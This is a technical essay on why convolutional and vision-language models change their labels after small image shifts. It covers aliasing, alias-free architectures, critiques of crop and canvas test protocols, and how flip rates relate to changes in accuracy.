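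### Networks that remove aliasing altogether

*Alias-Free Convnets* addresses all three causes. It starts from ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN design, and replaces the small blur with a nearly ideal filter, which splits a map into its component ripples and deletes the fast ones. For the nonlinearities, it uses a method Karras and colleagues developed for image generators. The network interpolates the map onto a finer grid, applies the nonlinearity there, filters out the fast ripples this creates and returns to the original grid.

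A ReLU's sharp corner creates arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite grid is fine enough to capture them all. GELU, the smoother function ConvNeXt usually uses, also creates frequencies with no upper limit. But a polynomial of degree *d* multiplies the highest frequency in its input by at most *d*. For example, squaring a wave doubles its frequency, since cos²(*ωt*) = ½ + ½ cos(2*ωt*).

The degree of the polynomial, *d*, determines how fine the grid must be. If the highest frequency in the original map is *F*, the map needs a sampling rate of 2*F*, and the polynomial raises the highest frequency to *dF*. On a grid with sampling rate *R*, a frequency *f* that is too high for the grid reappears at *R* − *f*. The filter can remove these false ripples only if they stay above *F*, so *R* − *dF* must be at least *F*. The grid therefore needs a rate of (*d* + 1)*F*, which is (*d* + 1)/2 times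 the original. For a polynomial of degree 2, the grid needs to be only one and a half times as fine.

*Alias-Free Convnets* introduces its changes one at a time, and the figures below are cumulative. The consistency figures are for random circular shifts.

| Change to ConvNeXt | Top-1 accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
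| Polynomial activation | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal filter before strides | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Extra activation before the first stride | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Alias-free normalization | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Finer grid for activations | 81.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The last row is the best available test of Azulay and Weiss's claim about nonlinearities. With a nearly ideal filter at every stride, the network still changed its answer for 3 percent of the images, and adding the finer grid eliminated those changes. The half-pixel results also matter for the original experiment because the crop protocol usually moves the content by a fraction of an input pixel.

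The final network is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the original. It took 418 hours to train instead of 84, and it takes more than six times as long to process an image. *Alias-Free Convnets* attributes most of the lost accuracy to the new normalization layer. The ordinary layer rescales each position separately, which can cause aliasing, so the replacement rescales the whole map by one number.

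Other designs obtain exact invariance without removing the aliasing. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* uses adaptive sampling, which moves the sampling grid with the image, and *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) applies the idea to transformers. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* uses a different sampling rule and reports 100 percent consistency on three small-image datasets. These guarantees cover circular shifts by whole pixels. In the ConvNeXt comparison, adaptive sampling was almost perfectly consistent for such shifts but only 93.2 percent consistent for half-pixel shifts, barely better than the unmodified network.

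*Alias-Free ViT* extends the alias-free approach to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from them using a mechanism called attention. It uses a form of attention whose weights come from sums over all positions, which a shift leaves unchanged for the same reason that it leaves a global pool unchanged. In the larger of two models, consistency rose from 91.4 to 99.5 percent for whole-pixel circular shifts and from 89.8 to 99.4 percent for half-pixel ones. Accuracy fell from 82.0 to 81.8 percent, and training time rose from 69 to 487 hours. Consistency falls just short of 100 percent because the model keeps GELU, since replacing it with polynomials reduced accuracy too much.

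Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026), in *UNet-AF*, reached a similar conclusion about polynomials with a network that sharpens blurred photos. Such a network outputs an image, which should move exactly as far as the input. They measured how closely it did so in decibels, where each additional 10 decibels means a tenfold reduction in squared error. Four changes to a standard network raised the score from 38 to 46 decibels. The fifth, a nearly ideal filter in the pooling layers, raised it to 82. Restoring any one of the ordinary pooling, upsampling, padding or ReLU then lowered the score by 35 to 41 decibels, while restoring the ordinary normalization lowered it by only about 1.

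A single faulty layer can undo most of the benefit of the others, which may help explain the modest gains from Zhang's blur. In this test, Zhang's version of max-pooling scored 47 decibels and ordinary max-pooling 46. A ReLU on a finer grid scored 79, although in theory it still causes some aliasing. The supposedly alias-free polynomial scored only 56, and Scanvic and colleagues suspect that it amplifies small rounding errors. Their network is about seven times slower than the standard one. These scores can't be converted into flip rates, because a classifier's top label can stay the same despite many small numerical changes.

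All the perfect scores come from circular shifts. When Shifman and Weiss tested realistic shifts of one input pixel, the alias-free ConvNeXt changed its label for about 1 percent of the images, compared with 3.9 percent for a small ordinary ConvNeXt. This suggests that aliasing causes most of the label changes under realistic shifts too. However, the alias-free network was less accurate in this test (74.9 against 78.3 percent), so the two networks differ in more than aliasing.

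Shifman and Weiss also used each network's internal features to find each image's closest match among 1,300 photos in the same category. A random one-pixel shift changed the match for 3.5 percent of images with the alias-free network and 17 percent with the ordinary one.

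## The case that the test produces the effect

Aliasing explains how a one-pixel shift can change a network's answer, but not why the Keras version of ResNet50 changes its answer for 29 percent of small pictures on a black canvas and only 14 percent of crops. Critics conclude that part of the effect comes from what the experimenters did to the photos. Petrini and colleagues made this objection most carefully, arguing that the canvas tests use unusual images and the crop tests change the content.

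Bruna and Mallat proposed in 2013 that image classification is feasible because small, smooth deformations leave a picture's content unchanged, so a good network can learn to ignore them. The shift experiments seemed to contradict this, since accurate networks changed their answers after a tiny movement. Petrini and colleagues therefore designed a test without cropping or an artificial canvas.

### Deforming the picture instead of moving it

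Their test uses diffeomorphisms, smooth deformations that a second deformation can undo, like stretching a rubber sheet without tearing or folding it. If *x*(*s*) is the brightness at point *s*, the deformed image has brightness *x*(*s* − *τ*(*s*)) there, where *τ*(*s*) is the displacement at that point. In an ordinary shift, *τ* is the same everywhere. Petrini and colleagues instead build it from random waves. The horizontal part is

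*τ*ᵤ = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ · sin(*i*π*u*) · sin(*j*π*v*)

where *u* and *v* run from 0 to 1 across and down the picture, and the vertical part has the same form. Each *C*ᵢⱼ is a random number with mean zero and variance *T*/(*i*² + *j*²), so *T* controls the strength of the deformation. A cutoff *c* excludes every wave with *i*² + *j*² above *c*². Their main comparison sets *c* to 3, which leaves only four wave patterns in each direction. All the sines are zero at the border, so the frame stays still and no content enters or leaves. They chose *T* so that points near the centre moved by about one pixel.

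They then compared the effect of a deformation with the effect of random noise that changes the pixel values by the same total amount:

*R* = typical ‖*f*(*τx*) − *f*(*x*)‖² ÷ typical ‖*f*(*x* + *η*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

Here *f* is the network's output, *τx* is the deformed image and *η* is the noise. *R* is called "relative stability", although a lower value means a more stable network. If a deformation changes the output by 0.02 on this squared scale and noise of equal size changes it by 0.5, *R* is 0.04.

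Before training, *R* was close to 1, so the networks were as sensitive to smooth deformations as to noise. Training generally reduced *R* to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern architectures. It stayed near or above 1 in fully connected networks and mostly in LeNet, a small CNN from 1989.

Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was roughly 0.2 · √*R*, which gives 2 percent for an *R* of 0.01, about 6 percent for 0.1 and 20 percent for 1. The logarithms of *R* and test error had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.62 for the effect of deformations alone, without the comparison to noise. The difference was smaller on most other datasets, and on SVHN, a collection of photographed digits, the effect of deformations alone had the higher correlation.

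| Dataset | Correlation of test error with sensitivity to deformation alone | Correlation of test error with *R* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The comparison with noise is the most useful part of this work for the dispute about shifts. A classifier that separates a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees has to respond strongly to small differences, and it will probably respond to some irrelevant ones too. On CIFAR-10, the more accurate networks were also more sensitive to noise. A flip rate doesn't include this comparison, so a network that changes its answer for 10 percent of shifted crops could have a particular weakness for shifts, or it could be sensitive to any change of that size.

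Still, the experiment doesn't show that cropping or the canvas caused the flips. Petrini and colleagues did not repeat the shift tests in a cleaner form, and their deformations keep the border fixed, so they don't include an ordinary shift. They measured how far the network's output moved, not whether the top label changed. Their main results also use the median over images, which could stay low even if the top label changed for one image in ten, although they reached the same conclusions with the mean. They also agree that stability to deformations alone doesn't correlate closely with accuracy, so they would not be surprised by an accurate but unstable network.

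### What a moving window replaces

The cropping objection is easier to quantify. In the 2019 crop protocol, Azulay and Weiss choose a square in the photo and then "shift that square by one pixel diagonally". If the square is *S* pixels wide, the two crops share (*S* − 1)² pixels, and the shift replaces the other 2*S* − 1. For a 224-by-224 crop, that is 447 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.9 percent.

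| Window width in the photo | Shift in each direction at a 224-pixel input | Share of the window replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 2 pixels | 1.8% |
| 224 pixels | 1 pixel | 0.9% |
| 448 pixels | ½ pixel | 0.4% |

Both effects are almost exactly proportional to 1/*S*. A smaller window gives the network a larger shift and more new content, so an experimenter can't separate the two just by varying the window size.

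One can reasonably doubt that 0.9 percent of the pixels can matter much, because neighbouring columns of a photo usually look alike. If the right edge shows grass, the next column to enter the window probably shows grass too.

But the share of the network's response that changes can be larger than the share of pixels that changes. With a 224-pixel input, ResNet50's last feature maps are 7 by 7, and 24 of the 49 positions lie along an edge. The network averages over each map, so these positions have the same weight as the centre. A diagonal shift changes the content along all four edges. If two labels have nearly equal probabilities, even a slight change in these positions could reverse their order.

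### Fragile crops

Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how often a small change to the visible region of a photo affects whether a network classifies it correctly. They had VGG16, Inception and ResNet classify every possible square window of a given size in 500 photos from ImageNet's validation set. An answer counted as right if the correct label was in the network's top five. They counted a window as fragile if moving it by one pixel, or making it two pixels narrower, turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

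ResNet was the most fragile of the three. At least one way of shrinking the window by two pixels reversed the result for almost 2 percent of windows whose width was 80 percent of the photo's shorter side, and for almost 8 percent of windows whose width was 20 percent of it. (The paper also calls this eight times as many, but the two figures imply about four times.) One-pixel moves followed the same pattern. For about 0.4 percent of the smaller windows, every possible shrink reversed the result.

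In a photo of 500 by 375 pixels, the larger window would be 300 pixels wide. Shrinking it to 298 removes 1,196 of its 90,000 pixels, or 1.3 percent. A change this small in the visible area can coincide with a change in the result, but it rarely does.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared the feature maps that the two windows produced. In the pairs they examined, the maps were almost identical in the first layers and clearly different in the last. This fits the cropping objection, because a network could amplify a small difference at the border. It fits the aliasing explanation equally well, because the move also changes the position of everything else in the window. They concluded from a further experiment with large pooling regions that the new border content matters in its own right.

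On CIFAR-10, adding small crops to the training data reduced the number of fragile windows, and so did standard regularization methods, which were tested separately. Each approach cut the number by more than 12 percent for windows 12 pixels wide, but many fragile windows remained.

### People have fragile crops too

The paper's title refers to a discovery about human vision. In 2016, Ullman and colleagues showed people an object and then smaller and smaller parts of it. When at least half of the viewers recognized a part, the experimenters tested slightly reduced versions of it, until they reached parts that people could recognize but whose reduced versions were all unrecognizable. These parts, called "minimal images", can be as small as 10 by 10 pixels.

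Minimal images support the critics' case because they show that a slight change in the visible area can remove what a viewer needs to recognize an object. A network that changes its answer after such a change may be responding to the content, as a person would. However, a one-pixel diagonal shift replaces 19 percent of a 10-by-10-pixel window, about 20 times the share it replaces in a 224-by-224-pixel window.

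Srivastava and colleagues tested whether people have the same difficulties as the networks. They chose 40 windows that a network labelled correctly and a slightly changed version of each that it labelled incorrectly. Separate groups of 20 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled the two versions. People's success rates differed by 14.5 percent on average, while the network's confidence differed by 56 percent.

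This comparison favours people because the experimenters chose pairs on which the network failed. But some of the human gap may be due to chance. With 20 people in each group and a true success rate of 80 percent for both versions, the two measured rates would still differ by an average of about 10 percentage points, in one direction or the other.

They also searched for the networks' minimal images in six of the photos from the human study. The networks had 13.4 per photo and people had 5.3. Some of this difference could come from the search method, because the human search followed only recognizable parts, whereas the network search covered every window. The differences in location are harder to attribute to the method. Human minimal images were centred on meaningful parts, such as an eagle's head, while the networks' often contained mostly background. In every photo, the two sets of locations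 overlapped by less than 6 percent.

People do depend on what is visible, but there is little evidence that they depend on the same slivers of an image as the networks. If a network changes its answer because the crop removed a strip of background, the crop contributed to the change, but the network is also giving weight to something people ignore.

### What resizing does to the pixels

Azulay and Weiss moved the square in the original photo and then resized the square, so the network's two inputs can differ in more than position.

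Suppose a row of the photo has stripes two pixels wide, with brightness 0 8 8 0 0 8 8 0 0. A window eight pixels wide fits this row in two places. A program halves the window's width by averaging each pair of pixels.

| Window | Source pixels | After halving |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0 8 8 0 0 8 8 0 | 4 4 4 4 |
| One pixel to the right | 8 8 0 0 8 8 0 0 | 8 0 8 0 |

The network receives flat grey from the first window and strong stripes from the second. Neither is a shifted copy of the other, so even a perfectly shift-invariant network could give them different labels. This is also aliasing, but it happens in the resizing program, before the image reaches the network.

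Stripes of exactly this width are an extreme case, and in smooth parts of a photo the two results would be nearly the same. The problem also depends on the size of the window. A 224-pixel window needs no resizing. When a program doubles a 112-pixel window by ordinary interpolation, a shift of one source pixel becomes a shift of exactly two input pixels, and the values away from the border move two positions without changing.

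Petrini and colleagues tried two interpolation methods and found that the choice affected their results when points moved by much less than a pixel. The effect of the choice disappeared at about one pixel, so they used that size for their main tests. In a typical ImageNet photo, most windows in the crop protocol shift the image by less than one input pixel, so the choice of resizing method could affect the crop flip rates.

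But resizing can't be the main cause of the flips on crops. The preprint's supplementary crop test, which resized each photo before moving the window, still gave flip rates of 5 to 10 percent. Srivastava and colleagues also fed the network windows exactly 224 pixels wide, without resizing them, and got the same results as before.

*Alias-Free Convnets* allows a rough comparison of whole-pixel shifts, which need no interpolation, with half-pixel shifts, which do. The unmodified ConvNeXt's answer changed for 5.2 percent of images after a random whole-pixel shift and for 8 percent after a half-pixel one. Even if interpolation caused all of the difference, about two-thirds of the changes would remain. The paper also reports a search for the worst shift, in which accuracy fell from 82.1 percent to 76.6 percent when the network had to classify an image correctly at every whole-pixel position tested,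 and to 73.7 percent for the half-pixel grid. So a half-pixel shift is no gentler a test than a whole-pixel one, although the table of window sizes might suggest that it is.

### How Azulay and Weiss answered

Azulay and Weiss had anticipated part of the objection and ran the 2018 crop test to answer what they called "a natural criticism", that resizing and inpainting might have produced their results. They moved the window through a series of horizontal positions. The networks' output was still jagged for many images, and the more modern networks again did worse than VGG16.

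That test avoided the objection to artificial canvases but was open to the objection to cropping. In 2019, they acknowledged that cropping removes information and that the two crops differ at the border, whereas embedding keeps the whole photo. The journal version therefore uses both methods.

Using two flawed tests is reasonable when their flaws differ. The flip rate at least doubles on the black canvas, where the photo stays whole, but it should fall there if lost content were the main cause. Ordinary crops give a flip rate of 5 to 14 percent, which should be near zero if the strange canvas were the whole cause.

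A critic could reply that cropping causes the failures in one test and the canvas causes those in the other. The film of the bear has neither flaw, but the bear changes its posture as well as its position. Shifman and Weiss's tests give the critic some support. A realistic one-pixel shift could still fool networks built to withstand circular shifts 11 percent of the time, so a design that handles the movement of pixels doesn't necessarily handle new content at the edge.

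### How 30 percent can turn into a loss of accuracy

The familiar short version of the result leaves out most of these details. Even *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, which keeps the original meaning, gives the figure without mentioning that it comes from small pictures on a canvas, so it seems to apply to ordinary photos.

Saying that a one-pixel shift cuts a network's accuracy by 30 percent also changes the meaning, because it counts every changed answer as a new mistake. The field's vocabulary makes this error easy to make. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, write of a "drop in DNN recognition accuracy", although their count of fragile windows includes those where a small change turns a wrong answer into a right one. They found that changes from wrong to right were about as common as changes from right to wrong.

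The preprint also reports a real loss of accuracy that a reader could mistake for the effect of a one-pixel shift. When Azulay and Weiss shrank photos to half their size and placed them at random on a filled-in canvas, the modern networks' accuracy fell from its ordinary top-1 level of above 70 percent to below 50 percent, a drop of at least 20 percentage points. The smaller size, new location and filled-in surroundings together caused this loss, which was present before anyone shifted the photos by a pixel.

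This helps the critics, since a network that already fails on half of the pictures may be easy to push from one wrong label to another. But it supports their complaint about unfamiliar images, not the one about cropping. Critics who blame cropping for the 30 percent figure are thinking of a different test, because the embedding protocol that produced the figure doesn't crop the pictures.

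## Does a changed answer mean lower accuracy?

A changed answer lowers accuracy only if the network was right before the shift. If the network was wrong and the shift changes its answer to the correct label, accuracy goes up. If one wrong label replaces another, accuracy stays the same. The flip rate counts all three cases alike, so calculating the change in accuracy also requires knowing how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right.

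### Sorting the flips by direction

Each image in a shift test falls into one of five groups. Let *RR* be the share of images that the network labels correctly both times, *RW* the share that go from right to wrong, and *WR* the share that go from wrong to right. The other images are wrong both times. Let *S* be the share that keep the same wrong label and *D* the share that get a different wrong label. Then:

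- accuracy before the shift = *RR* + *RW*
- accuracy after the shift = *RR* + *WR*
- change in accuracy = *WR* − *RW*
- flip rate = *RW* + *WR* + *D*

The change in accuracy is the difference between *WR* and *RW*, while the flip rate is a sum that includes both, so accuracy can't change by more than the flip rate. If 30 percent of answers flip, accuracy can fall by at most 30 percentage points, and it falls that far only if every flip goes from right to wrong.

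Here is an invented example with 1,000 images, 600 of which the network labels correctly before the shift.

| Group | Images | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same correct label | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| Right to wrong | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| Wrong to right | 105 | 0 | 105 |
| One wrong label to another | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Same wrong label | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 595 |

The answer changes for 300 images, a flip rate of 30 percent, but accuracy falls only from 60 to 59.5 percent. If all 300 answers had changed from right to wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 30 percent.

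*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) derives the same bound for language models on multiple-choice tests. A flip occurs when the model picks a different option after the order of the options is rotated. The model's accuracy under any two of these orders can differ by at most the flip rate.

They also derive an upper limit on the flip rate. If two answers to the same question differ, at least one of them is wrong, so with two views of each image the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. The Keras ResNet50 changed its answer for 29 percent of small pictures on a black canvas, so its two error rates add up to at least 29 percent, and its average accuracy over the two positions was at most 85.5 percent. This doesn't show how much the shift lowered its accuracy.

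A low flip rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a network that labeled every photo "golf ball" would have a flip rate of zero.

### How the directions balance in practice

Neither of Azulay and Weiss's two measures depends on whether the network's labels were right, so other tests are needed to compare how many answers a shift corrects with how many it makes wrong.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) gives a full count for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers asked it multiple-choice questions from the SEEDBench benchmark, then repeated them with slightly altered pictures. The percentages below come from their counts.

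| Alteration | Flip rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular shift of 4 to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 2.5% | 2.2% | −0.3 points |
| Scaling to 90% and back | 7.9% | 2.7% | 3.0% | +0.3 points |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 5.6% | 3.8% | −1.8 points |

Shifting the images changed 694 of 27,944 answers from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right. The share of answers that changed was more than 20 times the drop in accuracy. Scaling the images changed more answers than shifting did, but accuracy rose slightly.

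Qwen3-VL-2B isn't a CNN, and the shifts were larger than one pixel, so these percentages don't carry over to the networks of 2019. They do show how far apart the two measures can be in a real test. But flips don't always cancel out. They were clearly lopsided in the rotation row, and an alteration that makes pictures harder to recognize will break more answers than it fixes.

Similar cancellation occurs when the images stay the same and the network changes. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3 percent accurate on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4 percent of the images. Between two training runs of a smaller network, the error rate rose only from 30.24 to 30.29 percent, but 6.44 percent of the images went from right to wrong, so 6.39 percent must have gone from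 wrong to right.

Yan and colleagues then trained the second network to imitate the first, with extra weight on the images the first had labelled correctly. The share of images that only the first network got right fell to 2.35 percent, while the second network's error rate barely changed, at 30.47 percent. A developer can therefore make a network's answers much more consistent without making them more accurate.

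Language models offer some evidence on which answers change. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of nonsense words in front of test questions. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place, but it fell by about 20 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. The model's uncertainty about a question helped predict how much its performance on that question would change, but hardly predicted whether the change would be for better or worse. If image classifiers behave in the same way, many flips occur when two labels are nearly tied and the shift puts one or the other ahead. The roughly equal numbers of gains and losses in Srivastava and colleagues' fragile windows are consistent with this.

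### Why a random starting place keeps the average steady

For the embedding protocol, we can answer this question with a short calculation, without data on the direction of the changes in answer. Suppose a picture 100 pixels square sits on a canvas 224 pixels square, and the test moves it one pixel to the right. The picture's left edge can be at any position from 0 to 124. To leave room for the move, it must start at a position from 0 to 123, so it finishes at one from 1 to 124. Each range contains 124 positions, and 123 of them are in both.

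Let *a*(*k*) be the network's accuracy over all photos when the left edge is at position *k*. If every starting position is equally likely, then:

- accuracy before = [*a*(0) + *a*(1) + … + *a*(123)] / 124
- accuracy after = [*a*(1) + *a*(2) + … + *a*(124)] / 124
- change in accuracy = [*a*(124) − *a*(0)] / 124

All the terms cancel except those for the two extreme positions. Since accuracy lies between 0 and 1, the change can't exceed 1/124, or about 0.8 percentage points. It would be that large only if the network were always right with the picture at one edge of the canvas and always wrong at the other. If accuracy were 55 percent at one edge and 45 percent at the other, the change would be 0.08 percentage points.

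This calculation doesn't use the flip rate. For example, a hypothetical network could be 80 percent accurate when the picture is at an even position and 50 percent accurate when it is at an odd one. Every one-pixel shift would then change at least 30 percent of its answers. But with half the pictures starting at even positions and half at odd ones, accuracy would fall on the first half and rise by the same amount on the second, so the average would be 65 percent both before and after the shift.

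The same bound applies to a shift downwards. For a diagonal shift, which changes both coordinates, it roughly doubles to 1.6 points. A wider picture has fewer possible starting positions, so its bound is a little looser.

The calculation averages over all positions, but a test with one random position per photo will show some difference by chance. In the example with 1,000 images, 215 answers changed between right and wrong. If each of those was equally likely to go either way, the measured change in accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, so a two-point drop in such a test could easily be due to chance.

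The random starting position matters because a test that always starts where the network happens to be most accurate can show a systematic loss after a shift. The digit-recognition network in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* had regular peaks of accuracy, so a test that always started on a peak would show a real loss after a one-pixel shift.

An ordinary ImageNet test also uses a fixed position, the middle crop. However, the object's position varies from photo to photo by far more than one pixel, so the middle crop probably doesn't line up most objects with the network's strides in the same favourable way. Even if it does, the flip rate limits how far accuracy can fall. In Shifman and Weiss's test, ResNet50 changed its label for 5.5 percent of images after a random one-pixel shift, so its accuracy on the test images can't have fallen by more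 than 5.5 points, even if every flip was a new mistake.

### Where accuracy does fall

Accuracy did fall by about 30 percentage points on the half-size pictures in the 2018 preprint. The modern networks classified fewer than half of them correctly, and InceptionResNetV2 scored more than 30 points below its 80.4 percent on standard images.

That loss comes from the pictures' size, placement and surroundings, and a one-pixel shift could add little to it. By the symmetry argument, the shift can change accuracy by at most about 0.9 percentage points for a picture 112 pixels wide on a 224-pixel canvas.

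Accuracy also falls sharply when an adversary chooses how to move the image. Engstrom and colleagues found that it fell from 76 to 31 percent when shifts of up to 24 pixels were combined with rotations of up to 30 degrees. They also tested shifts and rotations separately.

| Allowed movement | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, worst choice found |
|---|---|---|
| Shift only | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| Rotation only | 67.9% | 45.0% |
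| Shift and rotation | 63.4% | 31.4% |

A random shift of up to 24 pixels lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The worst shift in that range lowered it by 15.5 points, so shifting alone didn't produce a 30-point drop. Most of the loss in the combined search came from rotation, which lowered accuracy by 31 points on its own.

Even without an exhaustive search, accuracy fell to 47.8 percent when Engstrom and colleagues tried only ten random combinations of shift and rotation per image and kept the worst. Shifts lowered accuracy more on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images. Accuracy there fell from 92.6 to 88.5 percent for random shifts of up to three pixels, and to 66.2 percent for the worst ones.

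The gap between the two columns arises partly because worst-case accuracy counts all the losses and ignores the gains. In the invented example with 1,000 images, the network was right on 600 images at the first position and 595 at the second, but on only 490 at both. An adversary who could choose the position for each image would reduce accuracy to 49 percent. The same 300 flips lowered accuracy by half a point on average and by 11 points in the worst case.

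In Shifman and Weiss's figures, the gap between the flip rates for random and adversarial shifts widens quickly as the range grows. These rates again count every change of label, right or wrong. For ResNet50, increasing the shift size from one pixel to nine raised the flip rate from 5.5 to 8.4 percent for a random shift and from about 14 to 30 percent for an adversary's shift. A 30 percent flip rate on ordinary crops is therefore possible, but it requires a search over much more than one pixel, and it still isn't a loss of accuracy.

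### What a flip rate is good for

Average accuracy doesn't measure how often the label changes between frames, a problem that anyone who runs a classifier on video will notice. Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and the label has a 5 percent chance of changing from each frame to the next. The label would then change one and a half times a second on average, although the share of correct frames might stay the same. A program that uses the label, for instance to count animals passing a camera trap, could make many errors.

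Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, measured this kind of instability on 3,139 short video clips. They chose one frame from each clip and collected up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers removed the frames that didn't look similar to the chosen one, about a fifth of them. On one of the two datasets, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 67.5 percent of the chosen frames correctly. Accuracy fell to 52.5 percent when they scored each clip by its worst nearby frame. Further training on video frames raised both figures by about 13 points, leaving the gap unchanged.

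The search for the worst frame accounts for much of that 15-point gap. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gu and colleagues in which the best classifiers lost only about 3 percent of accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Gu and colleagues didn't search for the worst frame or have people check that the frames were similar. As with shifts, average accuracy falls little, but accuracy in the worst case falls much more. Shankar and colleagues also call Azulay and Weiss's video evidence anecdotal, which is fair for a handful of clips, but their own datasets show that the instability is common.

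A user who sees an answer change after a shift also has good reason to distrust both versions. In Wani and colleagues' shift test, about 4 percent of the originally right answers changed, compared with roughly 10 percent of the originally wrong ones. Overall, 62 percent of the answers were right before the shift. Among those that changed, only about 40 percent were right before the shift and about 36 percent after it.

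In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested whether a model's answer is more likely to be right if it stays the same when the picture is altered. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another model that answers questions about pictures, 27 altered versions of each picture, including small shifts, crops, rotations and overlaid text. The model was right on 78.7 percent of all questions, and on 88 percent of those where its answer never changed, which made up 71 percent of the total. These figures imply an accuracy of only about 56 percent on the rest, which is not much better than guessing because most of the questions offered two possible answers.

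Much of this signal overlaps with the model's own confidence, which correlated with visual stability at 0.76. But confidence isn't always available or reliable. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of several small open models to predict which questions Gemini 2.0 Flash, a larger model from Google, would answer correctly. When 92 percent of its positive predictions were right, their predictor identified 40 percent of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21 percent for Gemini's own confidence at the same precision.

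## How much comes from the edge of the crop

When a crop window moves by one pixel, everything in the picture moves, and new content replaces a thin strip at the edge. The cropping objection blames the strip, while the aliasing explanation blames the movement. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) writes the split as an equation. Let *A* be the image, *T* a circular shift and *T*⁰ an ordinary shift that fills the vacated strip with zeros. Then

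*T*⁰*A* = *TA* + *E*

where the remainder *E* is zero everywhere except in the strip. A crop fills the strip with more of the scene instead of zeros, but the split works in the same way. An experimenter can therefore separate the two causes by using shifts for which *E* is zero, or by testing a network whose answer doesn't depend on *T*.

### Shifts that lose nothing

The black embedding protocol makes *E* zero. The column that leaves the canvas and the column that enters are both black, so an ordinary shift and a circular one give the same image. Lost photo content therefore can't explain any of this protocol's 29 percent flip rate, which is double the same network's rate for crops.

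The mean absolute change, which Azulay and Weiss report for the same images, also rises when the whole photo stays in view.

| Network | Mean absolute change, crop | Mean absolute change, black canvas |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 0.045 | 0.079 |
| VGG16, Keras | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| ResNet50, Keras | 0.058 | 0.093 |

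The change in the top label's probability grows less than the flip rate does. For the Keras version of VGG16, the probability moves barely more on the canvas than on crops, but the flip rate rises from 5 to 11 percent. I think this is probably because the leading labels' probabilities are closer together on small pictures, so a change of the same size swaps the labels more often.

### How padding gives away position

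The canvas still has its own edge, and a one-pixel shift moves the picture closer to one side of it. This can matter because a filter centred on the outermost pixel extends past the border, where the network has to fill in the missing values. Most networks use zeros. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that zero padding lets a network detect where something is in the image.

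As it slides along a row, a filter three pixels wide applies all three of its weights to a pixel in the middle but only two to the last pixel, because the filter's centre never leaves the image. A network can learn filters that use this difference. For example, a filter with weights 1, 0 and 0 copies every value one place to the right, so the last pixel's value is lost.

| Input | Output | Maximum |
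|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

The spot on the right is shifted past the edge and lost, so global pooling gives different results for the same spot in two places. Twenty such layers would erase anything within twenty positions of the right edge, so an effect that starts at the border can reach the middle of the picture.

To test how far the edge's influence reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank ImageNet photos to 56 pixels and placed each in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square 112 pixels wide. They added a black border of up to 512 pixels around the square and trained networks to identify which corner held the photo. A ResNet-18 could still do this with a 128-pixel border. In an ordinary 224-pixel input, no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge. Frozen filters from a network trained on ImageNet worked further from the edge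 than random filters did, so ordinary training seems to strengthen the cue.

Another experiment tested whether a network would use an object's position in the picture when the task didn't call for it. The network had to decide whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training pictures, one order always appeared near the top and the other near the bottom. Kayhan and van Gemert then tested the network on pictures that kept this arrangement and on pictures with top and bottom swapped.

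| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same arrangement | Accuracy, swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Usual zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the usual padding, the network had mostly learned to tell top from bottom instead of red from green. The wider padding removes the cue to position by letting every weight pass over every pixel. Circular padding also removes it, but joins opposite edges of the image, which lowers accuracy.

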